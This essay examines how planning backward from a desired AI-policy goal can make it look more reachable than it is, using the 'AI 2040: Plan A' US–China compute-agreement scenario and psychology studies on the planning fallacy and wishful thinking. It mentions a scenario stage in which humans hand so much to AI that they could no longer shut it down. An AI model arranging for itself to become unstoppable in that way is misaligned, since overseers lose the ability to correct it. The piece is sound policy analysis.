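# Motivated planning toward AI goals: how a pathway can make a hard goal look reachable, and how to check it

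## Planning backward from a goal, and how the goal can distort the plan

Backcasting is planning that starts from a desired future and works backward to the steps that would lead to it. Forecasting instead starts from present conditions and estimates what will probably happen next. For example, a backcaster whose goal is a national economy with no net carbon emissions in 2050 would ask what would have to be in place by 2045 for that to happen, then what would have to be in place by 2040 to make the 2045 conditions possible, and so on back to the present. The result is a pathway, the ordered steps that, according to the planner, lead from the present to the goal.

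Energy and environmental planners developed the method. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for studies looking 20 to 100 years ahead. Extrapolating present trends that far is of little use to a government, because its own choices will help change those trends. Public bodies have since taken up the method. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, describes scenarios of this type as starting from a clear objective and then identifying different pathways to it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends that officials use backcasting to find both what would enable a desired future and what stands in its way. The obstacles are easy to neglect, but a planner who finds no way past one has learned something useful about the goal.

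Planners use backcasting to work out whether and how a future could come about, but it doesn't estimate how likely that future is. Kok et al. (2011) noted that the resulting scenarios are often value-laden, and mostly either optimistic or pessimistic. With exploratory scenarios, planners instead imagine several futures, welcome or not, and see how a policy would fare in each. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* is one such set.

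Researchers have also tried backcasting on AI. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn, Mussio and colleagues describe a workshop that the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. Twelve participants received two descriptions of a flourishing society in 2045 and discussed what policies might lead there. The organisers added three historical case studies, on labour-displacing machinery, on electricity and productivity, and on the monopolies of a century ago, so that participants would compare their speculation with what had happened in the past. It is unknown whether the history made anyone more realistic, and the organisers suggest designing later workshops to measure this.

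### AI 2040: Plan A

A much longer attempt appeared on 9 July 2026, when a US nonprofit published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The group was already known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in which a race to build ever more capable AI ends badly. Plan A is the group's proposal for what should happen instead. Its six authors are Thomas Larsen, who started the project and had the final say on its content; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group; Romeo Dean; Brendan Halstead; Eli Lifland; and Ryan Greenblatt. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) wrote that nobody had publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth.

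Under the proposed plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate AI development to delay superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every task. The agreement depends on controlling compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Each country would declare its chips and admit the other's inspectors. AI companies would also open their research to outsiders. Kokotajlo told Axios for its *First look* at the plan that companies would withhold only the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system).

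The scenario runs year by year. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out its chapters, and four dates carry the story:

- 2029: the US president proposes the deal and China accepts. Both countries halt new training runs while they count each other's chips, and most of the world joins within the year.
- 2030: research restarts under the new rules. Without the deal, in the authors' default case, superintelligence would have arrived about now.
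- 2035: AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the member countries stop making it more capable. The pause is for work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.
- 2040: regulators relax the limits and a careful climb toward superintelligence begins again. Humans hand so much over to AI systems that they could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to.

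The same document sketches four other plans for the United States. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme, Plan C is to have the leading company use part of its lead for safety work, Plan D is to race at close to full speed, and Plan S is to shut down frontier AI development. The authors prefer Plan A to all four, though with some reservation about Plan S. When a reader argued for a near-total ban, an author from the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S "might even be better".

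On their front page, they call Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They recommend that governments carry out the plan, but they mean their account of what happens after that as a real prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and rewrote some sections of the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America has unusual foresight in the story and makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. Kokotajlo similarly told the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare in August 2026 that the team was deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices and had it do what they recommend.

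So the American decisions are stipulated steps, meaning that the author assumes they will happen without arguing that they are likely. This is sensible because it isolates the question of whether these decisions would work if the United States made them. It also makes the scenario a hybrid, because the story runs forward from the present like a forecast, but the author chooses the American decisions to reach the desired outcome.

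In practice, the two kinds of step are hard to tell apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a criticism by Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the draft, that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. (Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that sorts them.) For example, the scenario's government makes payments from its AI revenue, and in 2032 each American adult receives $45,000 while people elsewhere average $1,200. As Hamamoto notes, the authors do not consider this gap fair and attribute it to "a concession to political reality". So America chooses wisely except where the authors judged that a wise choice would be implausible. China's acceptance in 2029 is harder to place. It is part of carrying out the plan, which would make it a recommendation, yet Alexander says the team worked hard to make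 it believable because the assumption of wise choices does not extend to America's rivals. For anyone judging the plan, it is safer to use the stricter reading, under which only America's choices can be assumed without justification.

### Possible, likely, worth trying

People who argue about a pathway tend to conflate three claims that each need their own support: that a path to the goal exists, that the world will probably take it, and that it is worth trying to make the world take it.

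To show that a path to a goal exists, a planner has to describe one chain of possible steps, each of which makes the next one feasible. Detail helps because contradictions tend to be harder to notice in a vague plan. Showing that the path is likely requires comparing it with all the other ways events could go, and a vivid story doesn't help with that comparison. Whether the path is worth trying also depends on how good the goal is, what the attempt would require, how good the alternatives are, and what situation everyone would be in if the attempt stopped halfway.

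Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, first thought that too many improbable things had to go right for Plan A to work. He noticed that he had gone from this to "therefore unrealistic", and decided the better conclusion was that the problem is very hard and this is the best plan available. Greenblatt distinguishes from the start between whether Plan A is likely and whether it is worth pursuing. He says that it isn't likely to happen (the authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 percent), but that pushing for something like it is still worthwhile because inspection and open research would provide much of the benefit even if governments carried out the rest badly or not at all.

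Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He still sees some value in attempting it, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

The halfway case can also count against a plan. Tom Davidson, another researcher who commented on Plan A, worries that chips will pile up during the slowdown as "dry tinder", so that if the deal then collapses, the race will resume with far more compute. To address this, Plan A would have each side build its new data centres where the other could seize them or force their destruction. If that arrangement would hold in a crisis, Greenblatt's case for trying is strong even at low odds of success. If it would not, a failed Plan A could leave the world worse off than no attempt, so the odds matter much more.

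It can be honest to recommend something improbable. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. But it would be dishonest, or at least careless, to show only that a plan would be good and then claim to have shown that it is likely to happen.

### Motivated reasoning and what it is not

In motivated reasoning, wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence. They look harder for supporting evidence than for problems, stop looking once they reach an answer they like, and hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard, all without deciding to cheat.

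Planning backward makes it easy for the goal to distort the plan, because the planner starts from the conclusion. Suppose a pathway needs a treaty by 2029. Some treaties have taken two years to negotiate and others ten. A forecaster with no stake in the date would ask how long treaties usually take, but a planner who has already fixed the date is liable to remember the quick ones and find a reason why each slow one doesn't apply. Any one of those reasons may be sound, but they all favor the planned date, and in a pathway with a dozen steps the same bias can enter at each one.

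Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forward in time, which left less room for a desired ending to shape the scenario. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. But they later added a second, more hopeful branch. Mowshowitz calls this branch a hail mary, in which they make things turn out well to show that it is possible in theory. Writing forward only partly protects against distortion once a writer wants a particular ending.

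Three other things can look like this distortion in a written plan. One is honest error, in which a planner gets a step wrong. Honest errors should make the goal look too hard about as often as too easy. Kokotajlo described a possible one to Lawfare. In Plan A, little of consequence happens in American law before the deal with China, but he now thinks that serious domestic regulation would probably come first and would make the deal easier to get. If he is right, the original version made the goal look harder than it is, which is the opposite of what we would expect from wishful thinking.

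In salesmanship, by contrast, the advocate knows that the odds are worse than the pitch suggests. The AI Futures Project remarks that everyone in AI policy wants to say that their own favourite policies will have great consequences, and that testing those policies in detailed stories, which it calls scenario scrutiny, might turn up awkward problems. An author who publishes low odds that governments will adopt their plan has at least given up the simplest form of the sales pitch, but may still be too generous in predicting what happens after adoption.

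The last is open stipulation, which is how Plan A handles American choices. It misleads only when someone later drops the label and treats a stipulated step as a finding, for instance by citing the scenario as evidence that the US government would act in time.

An outside reader often can't tell which of these has happened. Alexander remarks that the safest speed of AI progress, as the team calculates it, also happens to end poverty and disease within a decade and give people now alive an interplanetary future. He says nobody made that a requirement and jokingly credits divine benevolence. It may well be luck, but the result could look the same if wishing for it had influenced the calculation, so someone has to go back and check the steps.

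### Four distortions

Wanting a goal to be reachable tends to distort a pathway in a few recognisable places. The example steps below are worth checking, though some may turn out to be sound.

- Assumed cooperation: someone does what the plan needs, though their own interests point elsewhere. Some advocates of racing expect the winner to slow down voluntarily for safety once ahead, with competitors close behind.
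- Compressed time: a step takes as long as the schedule allows, whatever such steps usually take. In Plan A's first year the two governments go from a proposal to near-certainty about where almost all of each other's AI chips are.
- Miracle steps: the pathway fails without the step, which makes it load-bearing, and nobody can describe how it would come about. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project was candid about this, hoping that delay would leave time for "some miracle" whose nature he could not guess.
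- Missing opponents: people who would lose by the plan never organise, sue, cheat or vote against it. Plan A has China building data centres in Canada, and one critic quoted by Mowshowitz could not see Canadian voters allowing it.

A miracle step may be possible. Many things have happened that nobody could have explained in advance, and a planner can reasonably leave room for them. The planner goes wrong by giving such a step a date and then making later steps depend on it.

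Critics also reason from what they want to be true. Someone who dislikes the idea of a slowdown can declare that China would never agree to one and feel no need to look into it. The same checks apply to people who decline to write a plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who say the world will muddle through should have to say how, and what muddling through would look like.

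## What experiments show about plans, wishes and confidence

Psychologists have studied several of the errors that can distort a pathway, but usually one at a time and in students with a few days' work ahead of them. They have good evidence that people expect to finish their own projects earlier than they do, and weaker evidence that wanting to finish early causes this. In the first experiments to compare planning directions, people who planned backward from the goal were more realistic than people who planned forward, so a pathway shouldn't be rejected just because it was planned that way.

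### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for it among 37 Canadian psychology students finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, and a worst-case date that assumed everything went as badly as it possibly could. The best estimates averaged 34 days. The students who finished took 56 days on average, and four others had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date.

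The researchers ran a second study, with 104 students, to test whether students made optimistic predictions just to impress the interviewer. They told some of the students in advance that their predictions would be compared with the results, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. For school projects, the students predicted an average of 5.8 days and took an average of 10.7. They had been 74 percent certain of meeting their dates, but they met only 37 percent of them.

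In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while they made their predictions. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work. Only 3 percent were about possible problems, and 1 percent were about problems the students had met before. When the researchers asked, most students could remember being late with something, but they gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for a friend's. A planner who finds a reason why each slow treaty doesn't count is explaining away past delays in the same way.

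Reminding people of their past did little to make their predictions more accurate. In the fourth study, 123 students had to complete a short computer tutorial within one or two weeks. Students with no special instructions predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how their earlier assignments had gone, but were still too optimistic by a day. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and write a plausible story in which that happened. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

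The average error had disappeared in the third group, and predictions were now too late about as often as too early. But individual predictions were still off by about two days, the same as in the other groups. Similarly, a reviewer who adds two years to every date in a pathway might make it less optimistic overall without getting any better at predicting which step will be late.

Outsiders tend to be too pessimistic. In the fifth study, another 123 students each predicted when someone else would finish the tutorial. They mentioned possible problems about four times as often as the people doing the work did. On average they predicted 8.5 days, 1.7 more than the actual 6.8, while the people doing the work had predicted 1.3 days too few. So a critic of a plan may well notice obstacles that its author missed and still overestimate how much they matter.

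These tasks are small, but Buehler, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, says the same error affects everything from household chores to subway construction. The error isn't universal. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project Management Institute, compares two sets of project data, one of which showed little or no planning fallacy for either cost or duration. A reviewer should expect a pathway's dates to be too early, but be willing to revise that expectation when the planner has a good record with similar work.

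### Whether the wish is to blame

Someone can underestimate how long a job will take because they forget about interruptions, even if they have no wish to finish early. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014) argues that many biases that look motivated could come from features of the task or other causes unrelated to desire. To show that desire plays a part, researchers need to compare people who have more reason to want an early finish with people who have less.

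Buehler and Griffin did this with Heather MacDonald in a 1997 paper. People expecting a tax refund, who therefore had a reason to file early, made more optimistic predictions than people who were not expecting one. Cash rewards for finishing quickly had a similar effect. These incentives changed predictions more than behaviour, as we would expect if wanting to finish early affected the judgment directly.

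MacDonald's earlier experiments, reported in her thesis *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), gave less clear results. People solved two rounds of anagrams and then predicted their time for a third. Some could win money for an accurate prediction and others for finishing fast. In the first experiment, the accuracy prize increased the optimistic bias, largely because those people took longer over the anagrams, but this did not happen in the second. There, people with the speed prize predicted shorter times and also worked faster, so some of their optimism was justified. The more informative finding is how people described their reasoning. Those with the accuracy prize more often said they averaged their past times, while those with the speed prize more often said they set those times aside and expected to improve.

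People's wishes seem to influence their beliefs more when the facts are uncertain. *Motivated Procrastination* (2024) reports a four-week experiment in which people had to complete a tedious task of unknown length. Those with more scope to believe what they liked became more optimistic about the work remaining and therefore put more of it off. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, surveyed Americans who had to return to their workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. As the return date approached, these workers became more optimistic about the risk of infection at work and less optimistic about the risk at home. The survey is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment.

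In both cases people were judging something they couldn't easily check. Much of a pathway to safe superintelligence is also hard to check. For example, nobody knows how long alignment research will take, so a planner who hopes it will take five years will find few hard facts that contradict that hope.

### Imagining an outcome

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even to someone with no stake in it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 American undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict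 an invitation to a major end-of-season game, although the groups didn't differ in their predicted win–loss records. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference.

Carroll thought people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind. In a 1991 review of this research, Derek Koehler argued more broadly that people become more confident in a hypothesis whenever a task has them treat it as true, because they then interpret the evidence in light of that hypothesis and are slow to consider alternatives. If he is right, imagining failure should also raise people's estimate of its likelihood, which is the idea behind the premortem.

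Backcasters start by assuming the goal has been achieved, and may spend months filling in how it came about. Later experimenters found that imagining an event repeatedly can make it seem even more likely, so people who write a long scenario are probably more affected than those who read it. Anyone who finishes a detailed pathway feeling that it could really happen would probably feel something similar after an equally detailed story in which the plan fails. We don't know from this evidence how large the effect would be for a plan of this size. Carroll's students spent a short time on a single event, and his mixed football result suggests that the effect may depend on how researchers ask the question.

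### Wishful thinking

Voters usually expect their own candidate to win, but wanting that outcome may not be what makes them expect it. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Some voters may have come to support the candidate they already expected to win, and others may have known something about a candidate that affected both their preference and their prediction.

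*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed only studies in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. Only 17 reports met these criteria, and most used games of chance. In a typical game, an experimenter tells participants what share of a pack are picture cards, says whether drawing one will win or lose them something, and asks whether they expect to draw one.

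When people had to answer yes or no, they were more likely to predict the card if they wanted it. Across 12 groups totaling 841 people, the odds of predicting the card were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't, roughly the difference between 40 percent and 60 percent of people predicting it. But when researchers asked for a probability or a confidence rating, desire had almost no effect. The average difference across nine groups was 0.01, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. In five groups that judged outcomes outside games of chance, the average difference was 0.20.

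One explanation is that people know the odds but, when they have to guess, choose the outcome they hope for. The effect of hope on yes-or-no answers tended to be largest when the chances were even, though this trend was not statistically significant. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) ran five more experiments, reported in *The desirability bias in predictions*, and found support for the guessing explanation.

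This matters for scenarios because each event in a story either happens or doesn't. An author may know that a treaty has about an even chance of ratification and still have to write one outcome. If the author's hopes settle every close call, all of them will go the plan's way, even though the same author might give a fair probability for each one separately. This is an extrapolation from people predicting cards, but reviewers can easily check for it by asking for a probability at each step.

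The card experiments may also understate the problem. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people hold back their optimism when they know that events could soon prove them wrong. A card player finds out within seconds, while someone who predicts what regulators will do in 2038 won't find out for more than a decade.

Even quick feedback doesn't always help. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected weekly predictions from American football fans during the 2008 season and gave them incentives to be accurate. They found the fans as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks, and four separate tests linked the optimism to what the fans wanted. Because fans pick their own teams, the study relies on statistical controls to separate the effect of desire from other differences between teams' fans. Still, the fans' situation is closer than a card game to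 that of someone who has argued for the same policy for years.

### Planning backward

In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) found that people who start from the goal are less optimistic than other planners, although the findings above might suggest the reverse. The paper describes its four experiments as the first test of a method that project managers had long recommended, and lists "back-casting" among the method's other names.

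The participants all wrote out the steps of a task. Some had to begin with the last step and work back, some had to begin with the first, and some received no instruction about order. They then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish:

| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
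| Writing an imagined 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project, with a later follow-up | 187 people recruited online | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

In every experiment, the backward planners expected to have less time to spare. Only the fourth experiment tracked when people actually finished. Among the 125 people who had finished their projects by the follow-up, forward planners finished 1.9 days later than they had predicted, and people given no instruction finished 1.2 days later. For backward planners the gap was 0.2 days, too small to distinguish from zero.

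The researchers say backward planning led people to predict later dates and had no matching effect on when they finished. Their figures for the completed projects make this less clear. Backward planners finished 2.6 days before the deadline, compared with 2.0 and 1.8 days in the other two groups, so roughly half of the reduction in bias came from finishing sooner. With only about 40 people in each group, neither the later predictions nor the earlier finishes are statistically reliable on their own. The overall reduction in bias is reliable, but it comes from one experiment.

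Wiese and colleagues suggest that backward planning helps because it disrupts the smooth story of success that people usually tell themselves. Across the four experiments, backward planners listed slightly more steps, reported more new insights and expected more obstacles, though these differences didn't appear in every experiment. Other remedies have worked less consistently. Wiese and colleagues cite some studies in which prompting people to think about obstacles led them to predict that they would finish later, and others in which it had no effect. In some research, asking for a detailed and concrete plan made people more optimistic. So detail makes a pathway easier to check but doesn't show that its author was being realistic.

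### Why the result may not carry over

The people in these experiments knew how to do what they were planning. Someone working backward from a finished essay reaches steps like writing the draft and finding the sources, which they have done before. A backward plan for safe superintelligence soon reaches "researchers solve alignment". Planning backward can show that this must happen before some other step, but not how long it will take or whether it is possible. The essay writer also had no opponents, whereas a plan for AI depends on governments and companies that may prefer a different outcome, and planners tend to neglect competitors.

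The participants also planned alone, and Wiese and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the method works for groups. They suggest on theoretical grounds that it could be most useful for projects in the distant future, but they haven't tested this.

The experiments were about timing, so it was reasonable for the researchers to mostly leave out failure. In the last two experiments, participants chose real projects with firm deadlines. The researchers excluded 17 people from the third experiment because they predicted that they would miss their deadlines, and in the fourth they measured bias only for completed projects. This means that backward planning helped people judge when they would reach a goal that they did reach, but someone reviewing a pathway needs to know whether anyone will reach the goal at all.

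The end date of an AI pathway also differs from the deadline in these experiments, and this could even reverse the result. When people reach an estimate by adjusting from a particular number, they often adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Wiese and colleagues accept that their participants may have anchored on the deadline, though they doubt that this explains everything. Anchoring would have made those participants more realistic, because they hoped to finish well before the deadline and starting from it would have pulled their predictions later. In a pathway to an AI goal, the end date is usually what the planner wants. If someone begins with safe superintelligence in a chosen year and fits the steps in before it, the theory implies that anchoring would pull every estimate toward what they want, though this still needs to be tested in an experiment.

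### Arnold's puzzle exercise

Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, has tried an exercise closer to a goal with unknown steps. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), he describes giving people a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around and seeing what happens. Arnold's participants had to write out a complete solution before moving anything, with a probability for each step, and try to get it right on the first attempt.

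He ran the exercise separately with three junior alignment researchers. Each looked at a hard level for a while and decided that it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70 percent chance, tried the plan and failed. They then did the same with a second assumption and a third, still at around 70 percent, although one researcher dropped to 60, and all nine predictions were wrong.

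The nine predictions were not independent, because each person tried the same level three times with the same misunderstandings. If each prediction had a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance of all nine failing would be about 2 in 100,000 if they were independent. Counting only each person's first attempt, the chance of all three predictions failing is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 in 37, which is still suggestive but much less dramatic.

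The players had some excuse for raising their estimates. A designer had made the level solvable, so if a player could see only one possible solution, that solution was more likely to be right than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a player would normally give an assumption a 10 percent chance, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the answer is some trick they haven't noticed. If exactly one of these must be true, the assumption's probability rises to 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. For it to reach 70 percent, the player would have to think there was only about a 4 percent chance of an unnoticed trick. After two failures, the players should have realized that unnoticed tricks were common.

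Nobody designed the arrival of superintelligence to be solvable, so there may be no solution, or none by the planned date. A planner who says an assumption must be true because otherwise there is no solution has even less justification than the players did.

The exercise was too small and informal to show how common this error is. Arnold had no comparison group, chose hard levels and wrote about the sessions months later. He also notes that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most of life, though in other ways easier than research because they give clear feedback. His girlfriend got similar results with another group, including people who were 90 percent sure. But a later group with more experienced and more pessimistic people did better, so the error is avoidable. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed after giving an appropriately low estimate. A third gave about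 50 percent on each of three attempts, and was still surprised by what went wrong. The exercise is mainly useful as an example of the error, because players said aloud that they wouldn't normally have believed the assumption and then gave it 70 percent.

### What goes wrong

Arnold says that working backward from the end is often the faster way to solve these puzzles, and he doesn't blame the method. Players who work forward, he says, tend to move whatever is easy to move, whether or not it helps them win. The same can happen in AI policy, where someone may spend years on a reporting rule because it is achievable, and not ask whether it leads to anything they want.

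The mistake is to treat the need for a step as evidence that it will happen. A planner who works back from 2040 and writes that inspectors must be able to find hidden data centres by 2032 has learned what the plan requires. If the planner writes in the next draft that inspectors will find them by 2032, and nobody has learned anything about inspection in between, the planner has turned a requirement into a forecast. People who plan forward toward an ending they want can make the same mistake, but working backward gives them more opportunities to make it.

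Arnold starts from a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, about people who say we might as well assume something is true because we are doomed if it is false. This can be a sensible way to decide what to work on. If a research project can only succeed in a world where alignment is fairly easy, the people doing it should plan for that world. But they have no reason to think they live in it, and they should also ask whether another project would do better if alignment is hard.

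A reviewer can therefore ask where each estimate came from, and what the author would have said about the step before the plan depended on it. For example, Plan A's pause lasts from 2035 to 2040. If those five years came from an estimate of how much alignment work remains, the reviewer can examine that estimate. If they came from how long the authors thought a pause could last, the plan still needs a separate reason to believe the work will fit in that time.

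## Writing out the steps and working out the odds

A reviewer can start by rewriting the pathway as a list of events, one per line. In a story, two governments can sign a treaty in one sentence and begin inspecting each other in the next, and readers may not notice how much had to happen in between. A list makes these gaps easier to see and gives the reviewer separate events to assign probabilities to.

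Next to each event, the reviewer notes what kind of claim the author is making:

- Predicted: the author expects the event if the earlier steps happen.
- Recommended: the author thinks a particular person or institution should do it.
- Stipulated: the author assumes it without argument.

One step can be two of these at once. Plan A both recommends and stipulates the US president's offer to China in 2029. Other stipulations are not recommendations. For example, Plan A stipulates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the default case because, as the AI Futures Project explains, a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 is Larsen's median estimate and rather later than his own.

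The reviewer then crosses out each step in turn and asks what would be left of the plan. Here are the main steps of Plan A, sorted in this way:

| Step | Kind of claim | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Stipulated | If it would come much sooner, the deal is too late |
| The US president proposes a deal in 2029 | Recommended and stipulated | The plan fails |
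| China accepts | Predicted, on the stricter reading | The plan fails |
| Each country finds nearly all of the other's AI chips | Predicted | Neither can tell whether the other is cheating |
| AI companies publish their research | Recommended and stipulated | Outsiders can't check how companies train their models |
| Both governments can disable the new data centres | Recommended | The plan continues, at greater risk |
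| The economy grows by up to one doubling a year | Predicted | Most of the plan survives |
| The deal lasts until 2040 | Predicted | The race resumes, with more compute |
| Researchers solve alignment during the pause | Predicted | The pause continues |

Plan A doesn't depend on some of the steps that critics find most absurd. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it could go ahead without any arrangement for destroying data centres, though it would be riskier. The main proposal for such an arrangement is a kill switch in each new data centre, which either government could use. Building Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia is a fallback for people who don't trust the switches. So if a critic shows that Canadian voters would refuse, the plan loses only a backup for a safeguard it could go ahead without.

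Economic growth is a less clear case. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the growth projections are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. This seems right for the inspections and the open research. But slower growth would leave smaller gains to share, and Plan A argues that it is better than a shutdown partly because an agreement is likely to last longer if AI keeps advancing and people receive a share of those gains.

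The plan depends on the 2030 date. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, give the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. So by his estimate, there is about an even chance that this happens before the president in the story has proposed anything.

The list should also include steps the author never wrote down. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the story only works if American politicians come to see AI policy and China policy as a single problem, which most of them currently don't. The same reader asked why an alarmed government wouldn't take over the AI companies. A reviewer can add the politicians' change of view as a step and a government takeover as a way the story could turn out differently.

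### Telling wishes from predictions

Richard Ngo calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast" and has complained that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are meant to be realistic. His main example is the handover of power to AI systems in 2040, which he thinks is much too fast. According to Mowshowitz, its authors would also prefer a slower handover. So readers who took the speed as a recommendation would be mistaken, and they could hardly have learned that from the story.

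Ngo also advised the authors to take the dates out, because people would focus on 2040 and miss the details. Mowshowitz thinks critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates. The final date is less firm than the title suggests. Rodriguez and Cox report that under Plan A the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment.

Larsen's answer to Ngo, that a supplement separates the goals from the realistic parts, is reasonable for readers willing to go through more than a dozen supplements. But Mowshowitz expects that most people who argue about Plan A will never read even the main text, and will know it as a few short claims, such as that America should make a deal with China. They won't see a label in a supplement, but an author can put the label in the sentence itself, as in "we assume that the president proposes a deal". Larsen has also said he would like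 to see many competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive, which would separate the goals from the realistic parts more clearly.

A scenario will be unlikely as a whole even if its writer always picks the most likely next event, so the word "prediction" needs care when it describes one. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

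Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the scenario's stipulations. He writes that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that ...". In the story, a president picks a strategy, and the companies, data centres and inspectors soon operate as it requires. Friedman points out that private firms own the laboratories, and that Congress, the courts and the states have their own powers. The assumption that America chooses well is therefore an assumption about many choices by people who disagree with one another.

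He is right that the scenario can't show whether such an agreement is politically possible, since it assumes one. It can still test what would happen after an agreement, but a plan also has to account for the difficulty of getting one. Plan A does this mainly in the odds it gives for adoption.

### How probabilities multiply

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. For three steps:

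P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A long scenario can be persuasive at every step and still be improbable, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Ten steps at 90 percent each have a 35 percent chance of all happening. At 80 percent each the chance is 11 percent, and at 70 percent it is 3 percent.

Estimating each step's probability given the earlier steps, rather than separately, can change the result a lot. Mowshowitz admits that in January 2020 he failed to predict the unemployment benefits that the US government later paid during the COVID-19 pandemic. He says they were predictable, because something like them was likely once lockdowns lasted for months. Suppose a forecaster that January had given long lockdowns a 2 percent chance and, judging the payments separately, had given them 2 percent too. Multiplying the two gives 0.04 percent. If the payments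 were 80 percent likely given long lockdowns, the right answer was 1.6 percent, forty times as high.

To avoid this mistake, the reviewer should imagine at each step that all the earlier steps have already happened, and ask what that world would be like. If China has accepted a deal, for example, whatever changed its leaders' minds would probably affect other countries' decisions too.

### The odds for Plan A

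According to Friedman, individual authors of Plan A give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and their analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That leaves a 52 percent chance that it holds:

- Low estimate: 0.03 × 0.52 = 0.016, or about 2 percent
- High estimate: 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.078, or about 8 percent

So the chance that governments adopt the deal and it holds for ten years is roughly 2 to 8 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give a higher range for adoption, 5 to 20 percent, which would raise the result to between 3 and 10 percent. Their range is for Plan A "or something like it", so more outcomes would count. Anyone who quotes odds for a plan should say how closely events would have to match it.

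In the story, the deal lasts until 2040, which by these figures has about an even chance of happening. If the risk were the same every year, a 48 percent chance of failure over ten years would mean a little over 6 percent a year. About two deals in three would last the six years from 2029 to the start of the pause in 2035. If the pause ran on until 2050 because alignment was still unsolved, only about one deal in four would last until then. The real risk would surely vary from year to year, but an open-ended pause needs a much more durable agreement than one that ends on schedule.

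Multiplying 52 percent by both ends of the range also assumes independence, meaning that a deal is equally durable however it comes about, which is unlikely to be exactly true. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI accident badly frightens both governments. After such an accident, they have a 40 percent chance of making a deal, and that deal would have a 70 percent chance of holding. Without the accident, they have a 2.5 percent chance of making a deal, and it would have a 20 percent chance of holding.

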